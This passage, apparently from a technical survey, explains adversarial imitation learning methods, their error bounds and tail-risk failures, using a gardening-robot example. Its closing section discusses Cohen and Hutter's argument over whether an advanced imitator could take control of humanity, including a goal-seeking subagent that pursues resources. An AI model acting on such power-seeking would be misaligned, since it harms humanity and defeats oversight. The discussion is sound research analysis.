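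Their remedy, TRAIL, uses two sets of images, one from the expert and one from the learner, that should differ only in irrelevant ways. They used the first ten frames of each attempt, before either the human or the robot had done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training pushes it to misclassify them, so it has to unlearn the cue. Żołna and colleagues also cut attempts short when the robot seemed to be succeeding, so that success remained a sign of the expert. The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. Both methods cut attempts short, and "altered images" means the program randomly changed the images' brightness, cropping and rotation.

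| Task | Altered images | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift, with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift, with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

TRAIL helped a lot when there were extra blocks, but it also needed the altered images. On four other tests without deliberate distractions, including stacking and inserting blocks, TRAIL performed as well as the expert, while GAIL without early stopping failed.

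Żołna and colleagues write that TRAIL requires no knowledge of the misleading cues. Nobody has to identify the individual cues, but someone still has to decide that the early frames contain nothing important. In the garden, that decision could be a serious mistake. If the robot flattens some flowers on its first trips, the early frames of its later trips show flattened flowers, while the gardener's early frames show intact ones. TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore this difference, even though it is the clearest evidence of what the robot has been doing.

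*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) approaches the same problem differently, by adding a penalty intended to make the discriminator rely on causal features rather than ones that happen to accompany the expert in the training data. The optimisation doesn't require specifying separate environments in which to compare the features. Żołna and colleagues doubt that generic penalties can solve the problem in general, because research on causality suggests that separating causes from coincidences requires additional assumptions.

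### When the expert sees more than the learner

Suppose the gardener waits whenever somebody is standing on the direct path, which happens on 20% of trips, and the robot's sensors can't detect people. In the recordings, the gardener waits on a fifth of trips for no visible reason. A robot that waits on a random fifth of its trips has the same recorded occupancy measure as the gardener, but it drives ahead on 80% of the trips when somebody is in the way, which is 16% of all trips. The earlier argument that a matching learner reproduces the expert's sequences of actions relied on the expert's choices depending only on the recorded state, whereas here they also depend on whether somebody is on the path, which isn't recorded.

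*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a similar example from a highway. A driver watches the tail light of the car in front and accelerates only when that car isn't slowing down, which always keeps the distance right. The learner has drone footage that doesn't show the tail light. If the car in front slows down half the time, a cloned policy accelerates at random, gets the distance right half the time and earns half the driver's reward.

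Inferring a reward from the footage doesn't help, because the distance in the footage is always right whether or not the driver accelerates. Any policy therefore appears to do as well as the driver. A policy that always accelerates looks perfect on this evidence, but it earns half the driver's reward.

Practice on the road would expose the problem if the recordings included the resulting distance, because the discriminator would receive distances that the driver never allows. Practice still couldn't solve the problem, because a learner that can't observe the tail light gets the distance wrong half the time whatever it does. The lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence it can reach is 0.43, on the scale where the maximum is 1.39. If the recordings contained only the driver's actions, the learner could match them perfectly and the discriminator would detect no difference.

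Bareinboim and colleagues provide a test for whether cloning can succeed despite hidden causes. Someone who understands the environment first draws a diagram of which variables influence which, including the hidden influences. The test then checks whether each action has a set of recorded variables that accounts for everything affecting both the action and the outcome. If every action has such a set, a policy that copies the expert's action probabilities given those variables earns the expert's average reward. An action does not need such a set if later actions cancel its effect on the outcome. If the test fails even when the learner can use everything recorded before each action, there is some environment consistent with the diagram in which no cloned policy earns the expert's average reward.

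They tried the test on four diagrams, with 10,000 randomly generated environments for each, and it correctly rejected one. On the other three, cloning with the variables the test selected came within 0.05% of the expert's average reward, while cloning with every recorded variable left gaps of 0.13%, 0.05% and 0.26%. The gaps are small because hidden causes have only a modest effect in most random environments, unlike in the tail-light example. But the first and third gaps show that using more of the recorded variables can make imitation worse.

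Bareinboim and colleagues also built a version of GAIL that uses only the selected variables and compares outcomes instead of actions. Using the extra knowledge that the reward increases with two of the outcome's five features, this version outperformed the expert in a simulation where standard GAIL failed to match it. As with TRAIL, the improvement depends on what someone already knows about the environment, and a robot that can't see people will pass the test if the diagram leaves out the person on the path.

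### Equal averages and unequal accidents

Even if every relevant quantity is on the list, an average can hide a rare, serious event. Suppose the robot should keep a metre away from people, and the engineer records how many centimetres inside that limit it comes on each trip. The gardener always steers it past people 1 cm inside the limit. The learner would have the same average if it kept its distance on 99 trips out of 100 but came 100 cm inside the limit on the other, which means hitting someone.

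| Feature of a trip | Gardener's average | Robot's average |
|---|---|---|
| Centimetres inside the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the centimetres inside the limit | 1 | 100 |
| 1 if more than 10 cm inside the limit, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared distance shows the difference because it grows faster than the distance. The last feature also shows it, since the gardener's total is zero and exact matching therefore rules out the act altogether. GAIL's discriminator could also detect the collisions if the state includes the distance to the nearest person, because the gardener never comes that close.

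However, the mismatch on the last feature is only 0.01, so an engineer who accepts mismatches of that size would accept the robot. How much the mismatch matters depends on the feature's weight in the reward. At a weight of 1, collisions reduce the average reward per trip by 0.01, and at a weight of 1,000 they reduce it by 10. The engineer could make the mismatch too large to overlook by recording each collision as 1,000 instead of 1. But the engineer would have to know in advance how bad a collision is compared with everything else on the list, and learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

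Matching the complete occupancy measure removes much of this freedom, but not all of it if the expert uses memory. Suppose a trip passes ten flower beds, and the gardener clips the edge of exactly one, chosen at random, because after clipping one the gardener takes care with the rest. If the state records only the robot's position, the robot can match the occupancy measure by clipping each bed with a probability of 0.1, whether or not it has already clipped another. It then clips one bed per trip on average, as the gardener does, but on 7% of trips it clips three or more. If the state also included the number of beds clipped so far, the two occupancy measures would differ.

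Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove a general result about such gaps. They measure tail risk by the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst share α of trips. Over the worst 1% of trips, this average is 1 cm for the gardener who always comes 1 cm inside the limit and 100 cm for the robot. They compare the occupancy measures of learner and expert by Wasserstein distance, which is the largest difference in total reward under any reward function that changes no faster than the state and action do. When this distance is at most δ, the tail risks of learner and expert can still differ by at least δ/α in the worst case.

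The theorem divides δ by α because the whole difference may fall on the worst trips. If the learner loses 0.01 more per trip on average, and all of the extra loss occurs on the worst 1% of trips, those trips are worse by 1. When δ is zero, δ/α is also zero, so the theorem concerns matches that are close but not exact.

### Training against the worst trips

A direct remedy is to include the tail in the training objective. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) add a term to GAIL that penalises the policy for its worst 10% of runs, as scored by the discriminator. They tested this method, risk-averse imitation learning, on five simulated robots, using the experts from Ho and Ermon's experiments. The table gives the average true reward over the worst 10% of runs.

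| Task | Expert | GAIL | Risk-averse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's bad runs were worse than the expert's on every robot but Walker. The contrast with average performance is sharpest on Humanoid, where Ho and Ermon had found that GAIL's average reward was at least as high as the expert's. The risk-averse method improved on GAIL in all five tasks. But Santara and colleagues used only 50 runs per policy, so each bad-run average covers about five runs, and one or two falls could change it a lot.

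Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not find such poor tails. This didn't surprise them, because the simulators are deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy. They also point out that the risk-averse method compares the learner's bad runs with the expert's average behaviour, so it ignores the risks the expert accepts. Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, compares the learner's tail with the expert's. For the tail term, it gives the highest-loss runs of both learner and expert up to 1/α times their normal weight. It then matches the reweighted occupancy measures as well as the ordinary ones.

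To make the tasks riskier, they added random noise to the actions in two of them and to the rewards in the other two. The table gives the average true reward over the worst 30% of runs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | Risk-averse method | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 | −1,527 | −1,419 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
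| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL came first on every task, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped the runner-up's on all except CartPole. It fell well short of the expert on CartPole and far short on Pendulum. Lacotte and colleagues report a clearer advantage when they average only the best ten of the last 100 policies from each run. Choosing those policies requires the true reward, which an engineer who relies on imitation doesn't have.

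Tail risk also takes more data to learn, because only the bad runs provide information about it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task, so the worst 30% is 30 demonstrations and the worst 1% would be only one. These methods can make bad runs like those seen in training less frequent, but they provide no bound on accidents that never occurred in training.

### Blocking unsafe actions

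If an engineer can say exactly what counts as an accident, the policy doesn't have to learn to avoid it from examples. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, add a safety layer between the policy and the controls. For a car, it works as follows at each step:

1. The policy proposes an acceleration and a steering movement.
2. The program divides the possible actions into a grid of small boxes. It looks for boxes in which every action leaves the car with an escape, such as an emergency brake, that avoids a collision whatever the other cars do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration.
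3. If the proposed action is in a safe box, the car carries it out. Otherwise the program moves the action into the nearest safe box.
4. The program stores the escape manoeuvre. If it finds no safe box at the next step, the car carries out the stored manoeuvre.

The program can't test every action in a box, so one version tests the centre and uses a bound on how quickly the danger can change as the action varies. If the car has a safe action at the first step, it stays safe until the end of the run. Unlike the limits from matching, this guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went.

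Geiger and Straehle designed the layer so that the program can still calculate the probability of each final action, and trained the policy using GAIL with the layer active. They prove that training with the layer is better in the worst case than adding it afterwards. For example, the learner might sometimes drift towards the car in front, and the layer would steer it onto the side strip. If it trained without the layer, it has never been on the side strip and may not know how to get back. Its error can then grow with the square of the trip's length, as with behavioural cloning, whereas it grows only in proportion to the length if the learner trained with the layer.

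Tests of the method used drone recordings of about 1,500 car journeys on a German motorway. In each test, the learner replaced one car while the others repeated their recorded movements. The first column of figures shows the learner's distance from the real driver's position, averaged over four seconds.

| Method | Distance from the driver | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.44 | 11% |
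| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.53 | 11% |
| GAIL, safety layer added after training | 0.59 | 0% |
| GAIL, safety layer during training | 0.57 | 0% |

The most important result may be in the first row, where GAIL imitated the drivers most closely but still crashed or left the road on about one run in nine. Adding a collision penalty to the reward didn't reduce this rate, and with a simpler type of policy the penalty raised it from 13% to 22%. The layer removed the accidents but made the imitation somewhat less close. Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it after training, so the worst case in the theorem was not typical here.

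The guarantee holds only if the program knows how the car responds to the controls and the other drivers stay within the assumed limits. Geiger and Straehle ignored cars behind the learner and left out journeys that began in an unsafe position. They also warn that planning for the worst case can make a car overly cautious, and that the grid is practical only when there are few controls. Above all, the layer protects only against what someone has defined as unsafe. It would keep a robot out of the flower bed only if the engineer had marked the bed on its map.

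### Inferring constraints instead of rewards

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is an attempt to learn from demonstrations what such a layer should forbid. The usual form starts from a reward the engineer already knows and infers which actions the expert avoided even though they would have earned more. For example, a constraint against crossing the flowers would explain why the gardener gives up 0.3 of an hour on every trip to avoid them.

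One version applies the maximum entropy model to the permitted trips only. Suppose the reward is −10 per hour. If all three routes are permitted, the model assigns a probability of 95% to the bed route and only 4.7% to the direct route. Forbidding the bed raises the probability of the direct route to 99.3%, which makes each of the gardener's trips 21 times as likely. Forbidding the long wait instead raises it by a factor of only 1.0003, because an expert in a hurry would avoid waiting anyway. The demonstrations are therefore strong evidence that the bed is forbidden, but almost no evidence that the long wait is. Forbidding everything the gardener didn't do would fit the demonstrations best, so the method also needs a penalty for adding constraints.

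With a constraint, the robot doesn't need to know the exact penalty for crossing the flower bed. If the direct path closes, a robot that has learned a ban waits. If the gardener only mildly disliked crossing the bed, the ban makes the robot too cautious, but that is usually the better mistake.

The method can fail if the engineer assumes the wrong reward. If the gardener takes the direct route because it is more pleasant, and the engineer's reward includes only time, the method will infer a ban that doesn't exist. Lindner and colleagues' method, which uses several experts, avoids this assumption.

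The constraints can also only use recorded features. If the engineer records time but not position, the method can only learn to forbid trips that take 0.2 hours, and a robot that crosses the flowers more slowly will obey the rule. Some versions infer a limit on an average instead of a complete ban, which again does not rule out the worst trips.

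## Matching from limited demonstrations and imperfect training

The limits on unsafe acts assume that the learner matches the expert's true behaviour and that training has converged. In practice, a project has a finite set of recordings, a discriminator of limited size and a finite training run, and each of these leaves some difference between the learner and the expert.

### How the errors add up

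The 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, which compared cloning with GAIL, also covers the case where GAIL has only samples to work from. Let p be the expert's occupancy measure and q the learner's, both scaled to add up to 1, and let p̂ and q̂ be the estimates from recorded steps. In this analysis a discriminator D is any function from an allowed class that gives a score to each state-action pair. The distance between two occupancy measures is the largest difference in average score:

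d(p, q) = max over D of [ Σ p D − Σ q D ]

Training can compare only p̂ with q̂, but the true distance is at most a sum of three parts:

d(p, q) ≤ d(p, p̂) + d(p̂, q̂) + d(q̂, q)

The first part is sampling error from the demonstrations, and the last is sampling error from the learner's practice runs. Training reduces the middle part, which is at most the smallest mismatch that any policy in the learner's class could reach, plus the amount by which training falls short of that minimum.

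To get from distances to rewards, suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in the class, plus a constant, and let c be the smallest possible total of the weights' absolute values. Then

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ c/(1 − γ) × (policy-class error + sampling error + optimisation error)

The three errors add up, and the discriminator's limitations multiply the total by a factor of c. If the true reward has a weight of −1 on time and −2 on the flower bed, and the class contains both features and their negatives, c is at most 3. With γ = 0.99, a sampling error of 0.002 and an optimisation error of 0.001 can then reduce total reward by up to 0.9. If no combination of functions in the class equals the true reward, the theorem gives no limit on the loss.

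Like Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2, this theorem is a poor guide to how much data a real task needs. For scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, one part of the sampling error is 12√(3.69/m), where m is the number of recorded pairs. The smallest Humanoid dataset in Ho and Ermon's experiments had about 4,000 pairs, which gives 0.36 when the largest possible difference is 2. Dividing by 1 − γ makes the bound useless, yet GAIL reached the expert's level with that dataset. The theorem also assumes that the pairs are independent, but successive steps of one trip are not.

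The learner's own sampling error matters for rare accidents. If a robot completes 300 practice trips without entering the flower bed, it might still enter the bed on 1% of trips, because a robot with that rate has a 4.9% chance of avoiding the bed on all 300. More practice trips reduce this uncertainty without requiring more demonstrations.

### Why a weaker discriminator certifies less

A discriminator that can represent almost any function can also memorise the recordings. Suppose the gardener pauses on each trip at one of 1,000 points along the path, chosen at random, and ten recorded trips show ten different points. A memorising discriminator gives those ten points a score of 1 and the rest 0. Its average score is 1 on the recordings and 0.01 on the gardener's next trips, so it measures a distance of 0.99 between them even though the gardener's behaviour hasn't changed. A robot trained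 against it would learn to pause only at the ten recorded points.

A discriminator whose output depends only on whether the robot is on the paving avoids this error, because its average is the same for old and new trips. But it would also accept a robot that always stopped in front of the neighbour's gate. In the extreme case, as Xu and colleagues point out, a discriminator class that contains only constant functions always gives a distance of zero, however badly the learner behaves. A simpler class therefore has a smaller sampling error but a larger c, and the best choice is a class of intermediate complexity.

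They tested this trade-off on three simulated robots with a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in a discriminator's output between similar inputs. Moderate penalties of 0.1 or 1 gave better policies than no penalty or a penalty of 10. Using fewer layers, which should also help in theory, made no clear difference.

How much a small measured distance tells us about safety depends on the class of discriminators used to measure it. The Jensen–Shannon limit on how often the learner performs a forbidden act used a discriminator that outputs 0 for that act and 1/2 for everything else. If the network can't represent that function, or the penalty rules it out, the measured distance may be small even when the learner performs the act often.

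### How the gap grows with the length of the task

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains the advantage of adversarial imitation on long tasks with an example similar to a robot following a path beside a pond. If the robot takes a wrong turn at the first step, it falls into the water and stays there for the rest of the T-step trip, with a penalty of 1 per step. If it takes that turn with probability p, its total penalty is about pT on average.

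Cloning compares actions only in the states the gardener visits. The wrong turn affects one step out of T, so the average error per step is p/T. With T = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001 per step, p can be as high as 0.1, which gives a loss of 10. A discriminator applied to the robot's own trips also picks up all the later steps in the water, so the average mismatch is about p. The same tolerance then limits p to 0.001 and the loss to 0.1.

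Swamy and colleagues prove worst-case bounds for families of methods. In the table, ε is the average error per step, and H is the most total reward that a single mistake can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

| Family | What it requires | Loss is at most of the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning and similar methods | Recordings | εT² |
| GAIL and similar methods | Recordings and practice | εT |
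| DAgger and similar methods | Practice and an expert who answers queries | εHT |

ε measures different things in different rows, so the linear bound is not as good as it looks. Suppose the robot has a 0.001 chance of falling into the pond at each step. It loses about 5 over 100 steps, and this loss grows with the square of T until falling becomes almost certain. The average mismatch measured by the discriminator is about 0.05. Reducing that to 0.001 requires lowering the chance of falling to about one in 50,000 per step. Adversarial training detects the consequences of rare mistakes, but the policy still has to become accurate enough to avoid them.

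Matching whole trips is also a harder optimisation problem than cloning. If each action leads to a new state, the learner has to search through every sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million sequences, while cloning makes 20 separate choices between two actions.

Experiments support the difference when demonstrations are scarce. Xu and colleagues gave each method three demonstrations and found that cloning fell further behind GAIL as they raised γ, which increases the effective length of the task. With plenty of demonstrations, cloning was competitive. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) give a possible reason why adversarial methods succeed with a single demonstration. They prove that, for one version of the method on a class of problems modelled on walking robots, the gap is at most 1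 however long the task is.

Foster and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth in cloning's loss bound by bounding the difference between whole trajectories instead of the error at an average step. For a deterministic expert in a class of 1,000 policies, 700 demonstrations reduce the relevant error to about 0.01, ignoring constants. If each step can earn at most 1, the bound on the loss for a 100-step task is then about 1, compared with 100 from the average-step argument.

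This result assumes that the same policy applies at every step. If the learner needs a separate policy for each step, the growth is quadratic again. For experts who act at random, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, though it becomes linear under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. They also prove that querying the expert during training can't improve on cloning without further assumptions. The advantage of adversarial imitation therefore depends on the expert and the task, not just the task's length.

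### Faster rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Most earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrink with 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for the maximum causal entropy method. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, that the bonus for randomness is fixed, that different weights always produce different behaviour, and that a program finds the best weights exactly.

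The faster rate comes from the shape of the loss. The loss calculated from n demonstrations is the true loss plus a straight slope:

L̂(w) = L(w) − w·Δ

where Δ is the error in the estimated feature expectations, which shrinks with 1/√n. Near its lowest point the true loss curves upwards like a bowl. With one weight and L(w) = ½(w − w*)², the slope moves the lowest point from w* to w* + Δ, where the true loss is only ½Δ² higher. If Δ is 0.1, this costs 0.005. With 100 times as many demonstrations, Δ is about 0.01 and the cost is 0.00005.

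Their bound applies to KL(expert ‖ learner), the divergence between the distributions of whole trips. If each action has only one possible outcome and the expert fits the model, this divergence is about d/(2n) for d features and a large number n of demonstrations. With three features and 150 demonstrations, it is about 0.01. If the learner does something on a share u of its trips that the expert never does, the divergence is at least −log(1 − u). A divergence of 0.01 therefore means that the learner does anything the expert never does on at most about 1% of trips.

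However, the model can't exactly match an expert who never performs an act, because weights of limited size give every action some probability. The theorem covers this case, but the divergence can't fall below that of the best policy in the model. If the largest permitted penalty leaves a 0.1% chance of entering the flower bed, more demonstrations will not remove that chance.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model. They don't know whether any practical method achieves the best possible rate when outcomes are random. Cloning has a similar 1/n rate if the expert's policy has a simple form, so they recommend inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is simple but the policy isn't. The paper is purely theoretical.

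### Faster rates from regularisation

In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) count both the demonstrations and the practice that the learner needs. Their method penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy, such as one cloned from the demonstrations or a random one. In each of K rounds, it plans a new policy with a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, runs that policy for one episode, and adjusts the reward.

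With N demonstrations, the gap shrinks with 1/K + 1/N. To reach a gap of ε, K and N need to grow with 1/ε, whereas the best earlier results for general experts and general classes of functions required them to grow with 1/ε². The theorem assumes that the learner's functions can represent the values that arise in planning and are not too complex. It doesn't require the learner to know the transition probabilities or the expert to be deterministic.

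The gap in this theorem includes the two penalties, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the learner matches the expert. Suppose each visit to the garden is a complete task, and the gardener goes left at the fork on 80% of visits. With both penalties at strength 1, equal weight on the expert's and the learner's behaviour, and a reference policy that chooses each side equally often, the exact solution goes left on only 66% of visits. Weaker penalties bring the solution closer to 80% but weaken the bound, because the penalty strengths appear in its denominators. Zhou and colleagues state this limitation, and note that the slower rate is unavoidable for the ordinary gap when experts act at random. They report no experiments, so the result is best read as an explanation of why regularisation helps, not as a way to certify a policy with fewer demonstrations.

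### Starting from a cloned policy and a cloned reward

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested, has mostly given disappointing results. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that the cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began, and that the overall gain was very small. They attribute this to the other networks, which start with random weights and give the policy misleading feedback.

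In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same diagnosis by splitting the final gap into initial reward error, initial policy error, sampling error and optimisation error. Cloning reduces only the initial policy error. Their method, CoPT-AIL, also reduces the initial reward error by using the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities as the initial reward.

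This works because, if the expert is optimal in the maximum entropy sense, the logarithm of its action probabilities is a shaped version of the true reward. It therefore gives the correct differences in value between policies. AIRL's basic form learns the same function, which transfers badly to a new environment but is a good starting point in the original one.

Let M be the number of state-action pairs and T the length of the task. Apart from constants and logarithms, the earlier bound for training without a cloned start was

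√(MT²/K) + √(MT³/N) + √(T⁴/K)

and the bound for CoPT-AIL is

C·MT²/(KN) + √(MT²/N) + √(MT⁴/(KN))

C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If, at a given step, the gardener is on the soil in one trip in 10,000 and the clone is there in one in 100, C is at least 100. The new bound is better once N is large enough compared with C.

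The theorem's middle term doesn't contain K, so no amount of practice removes the error from having few demonstrations. With 100 state-action pairs and ten steps, it takes about 10,000 demonstrations to bring that term down to 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total. The theorem also covers only environments small enough to list every state.

CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods on all eight simulated control tasks tested, and came close to the expert with much less practice on four. Starting from a cloned policy alone was about as slow as starting from scratch, and was unstable on two tasks. The comparison used only three runs per task, but the pattern agrees with the theory and with Orsini and colleagues' earlier findings.

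### Why training may not settle

The policy and the discriminator can chase each other indefinitely. Suppose the gardener now goes left at the fork on 60% of visits. The discriminator rewards going left by the gardener's rate minus the robot's latest rate, and the robot then picks whichever side has the higher reward:

- Robot goes left on 100% of visits: reward for left = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so it switches to right.
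- Robot goes left on 0% of visits: reward for left = 0.6 − 0 = +0.6, so it switches back to left.

The robot alternates forever between two wrong policies. Small updates can also circle the solution, because by the time the robot reaches 60%, the discriminator may have built up a reward that makes it overshoot.

One remedy is to add up the rewards from all rounds. If the robot starts by going left, the total reward for left after each of the five rounds is −0.4, 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and 0. The robot goes left in rounds one, three and five, so it averages exactly 60%, although no single policy matches the gardener. A second remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, which makes the robot's choice change smoothly with the reward. With a bonus of strength 1, the total settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the robot goes left on 60% of visits.

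Swamy and colleagues prove that both remedies work when the environment has finitely many states and the learner can represent every policy. One player must learn to do nearly as well over time as its best fixed choice, and the other must respond optimally. If the responding player is the policy, it also gets a bonus for randomness. Under these conditions, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the length of the task and the required accuracy, but only logarithmically with the number of states.

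Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that linear rewards make the loss for the weights convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The maximum likelihood loss is not guaranteed to be convex when actions have random outcomes. For neural networks, the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues cites a proof that GAIL converges, but the proof depends on complicated assumptions about the networks.

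Several of these guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, which Zhou and colleagues' method and CoPT-AIL both return. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture has a 0.1% chance of using the first policy on any trip. This barely changes the average reward, but if the first policy drives through the flower bed, the mixture has about the same 0.1% chance of doing so. Engineers normally keep the last policy, which may be better or worse than the mixture and which these theorems don't cover.

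### Rewards that prolong or end a run

In tasks that can end early, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), encourages long runs because it is always positive. An always-negative reward, such as log D, encourages short ones.

Suppose a trip ends when the robot delivers the parcel or hits a wall, and the gardener delivers it in five steps. A robot that copies the gardener gets D = 0.5 at each step, and clumsy behaviour gets D = 0.1.

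| Behaviour | Total of −log(1 − D) | Total of log D |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver in five steps like the gardener | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Circle in front of the door for 100 steps | 10.5 | −230 |
| Hit the wall on the first step | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The positive reward favours circling and the negative one favours hitting the wall. Neither reward favours what the gardener did, although the discriminator correctly identifies the bad behaviour in both cases.

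Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a method by Kostrikov and colleagues, deals with this by adding an absorbing state, where the agent stays after a run ends. The discriminator scores that state too. If all runs count as 100 steps, the gardener spends 95 of them in the absorbing state. A robot that delivers on time and gets D = 0.5 at every step now receives a total of 69 under GAIL's reward, while the robot that circles still receives 10.5.

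Orsini and colleagues tested the effect on five simulated tasks in which bad behaviour, such as falling over, ends the run early. Without the absorbing state, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives, but adding the state removed this advantage. They conclude that much of the earlier success came from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation. High scores on walking tasks are therefore weak evidence of a match unless the experiment controls for the length of runs.

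### Video games and large comparisons

An early attempt to use AIRL outside simulated robotics went badly. Tucker, Gleave and Russell applied it to two games in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018). The games were Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, and Enduro, an Atari racing game. An Atari state has 28,224 numbers after the usual processing, compared with 376 for the simulated robot Humanoid. The expert was a program trained on the true score, and each learner had eight recorded games.

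With only the changes needed to process images, AIRL scored zero on Enduro, the same as random play. Tucker and colleagues then trained the discriminator on behaviour from several rounds at a time, kept the average and spread of the rewards constant, and in some versions compressed each image to a short list of numbers. The best versions came close to the expert on Catcher. On Enduro they learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and their scores remained far below the expert's, which was over 400.

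Tucker and colleagues also measured how much the discriminator had memorised by showing it new games by the same expert. A discriminator at equilibrium should be wrong about these half the time, but theirs was wrong more often, so it had learned to recognise the particular recordings it was trained on. Giving the discriminator more training data greatly reduced this memorisation. On Enduro, compressing the images reduced it even more than using 16 times as much data did, but the amount of data had a larger effect on the policy's score, so memorisation was only part of the problem.

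Orsini and colleagues later compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten robotics tasks. Adversarial imitation worked very well on the four easiest tasks even with an unrestrained discriminator. Restraining the discriminator mattered more on the harder tasks, where ordinary techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did about as well as specialised ones. How the inputs were scaled often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning method.

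AIRL's special form of discriminator didn't improve the policies. Including log π made performance worse, mainly because it worked badly with a reinforcement learning method that reuses old data. The shaping term made little difference, but these tests measured imitation, and Fu and colleagues had added the term to help with transfer.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), was best with demonstrations from trained programs, while GAIL's was best with human ones. Human demonstrations also required a smaller, more heavily regularised discriminator. In the two tasks with human data, people could stop when they had finished but the robot had to continue for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this favours GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike AIRL's divergence, stays finite whatever the learner does. If they are right, AIRL's divergence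 limits forbidden acts more strictly but is harder to train with when the demonstrators are people, though two tasks are not much evidence.

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in a common setup, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial ones. Tuning is itself a problem. Orsini and colleagues compared settings by the true reward each trained policy earned, but an engineer who had that reward would have little need for imitation.

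## Whether a policy that cannot be told from the expert is safe

Better training may narrow the remaining gaps between a learner and its expert, but researchers disagree about whether a very capable learner would be safe even if nobody could tell its behaviour from a human's. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a learner would very probably not cause human extinction.

They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept extinction. A learner that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate humans extremely poorly and be easy to tell from one, but an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well. This is the argument from a 0-or-1 feature, where the feature is "takes control of humanity" and the expert is all of humanity.

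One objection is that no human has ever been able to take control, so history is poor evidence of what people would do with the chance. In the situations the demonstrations cover, it doesn't matter why people held back. If the gardener stays off the roof only because the ladder is too short, a robot that matches the gardener stays off it too. But if someone gives the robot a longer ladder, the recordings no longer cover its situation. The same is true of a learner that thinks faster than any person or runs as thousands of copies. The mathematics of matching supports Cohen and Hutter's case as long as the learner's situation resembles the demonstrators', but beyond that their case depends on how the network generalises.

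### Goals inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter paraphrase and reply to six arguments that imitation could lead to extinction. Three of these arguments involve a subagent, a part of the learner that pursues a goal.

The Attention Director Argument comes from a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, so some part of the learner, a subagent, makes those choices with accuracy as its goal. Control over humanity's resources makes most goals easier to achieve, so the subagent will try to get it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent needs a model of what its choices do, and that its choices have only ever affected the calculation of the next prediction. A model with only this effect fits all past experience and is simpler than one that adds effects on the outside world, for example through a quirk of the hardware. The subagent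 would have no reason to look for such effects. The reply succeeds against the argument as stated, but it relies on networks learning the simpler model, which is a claim about generalisation.

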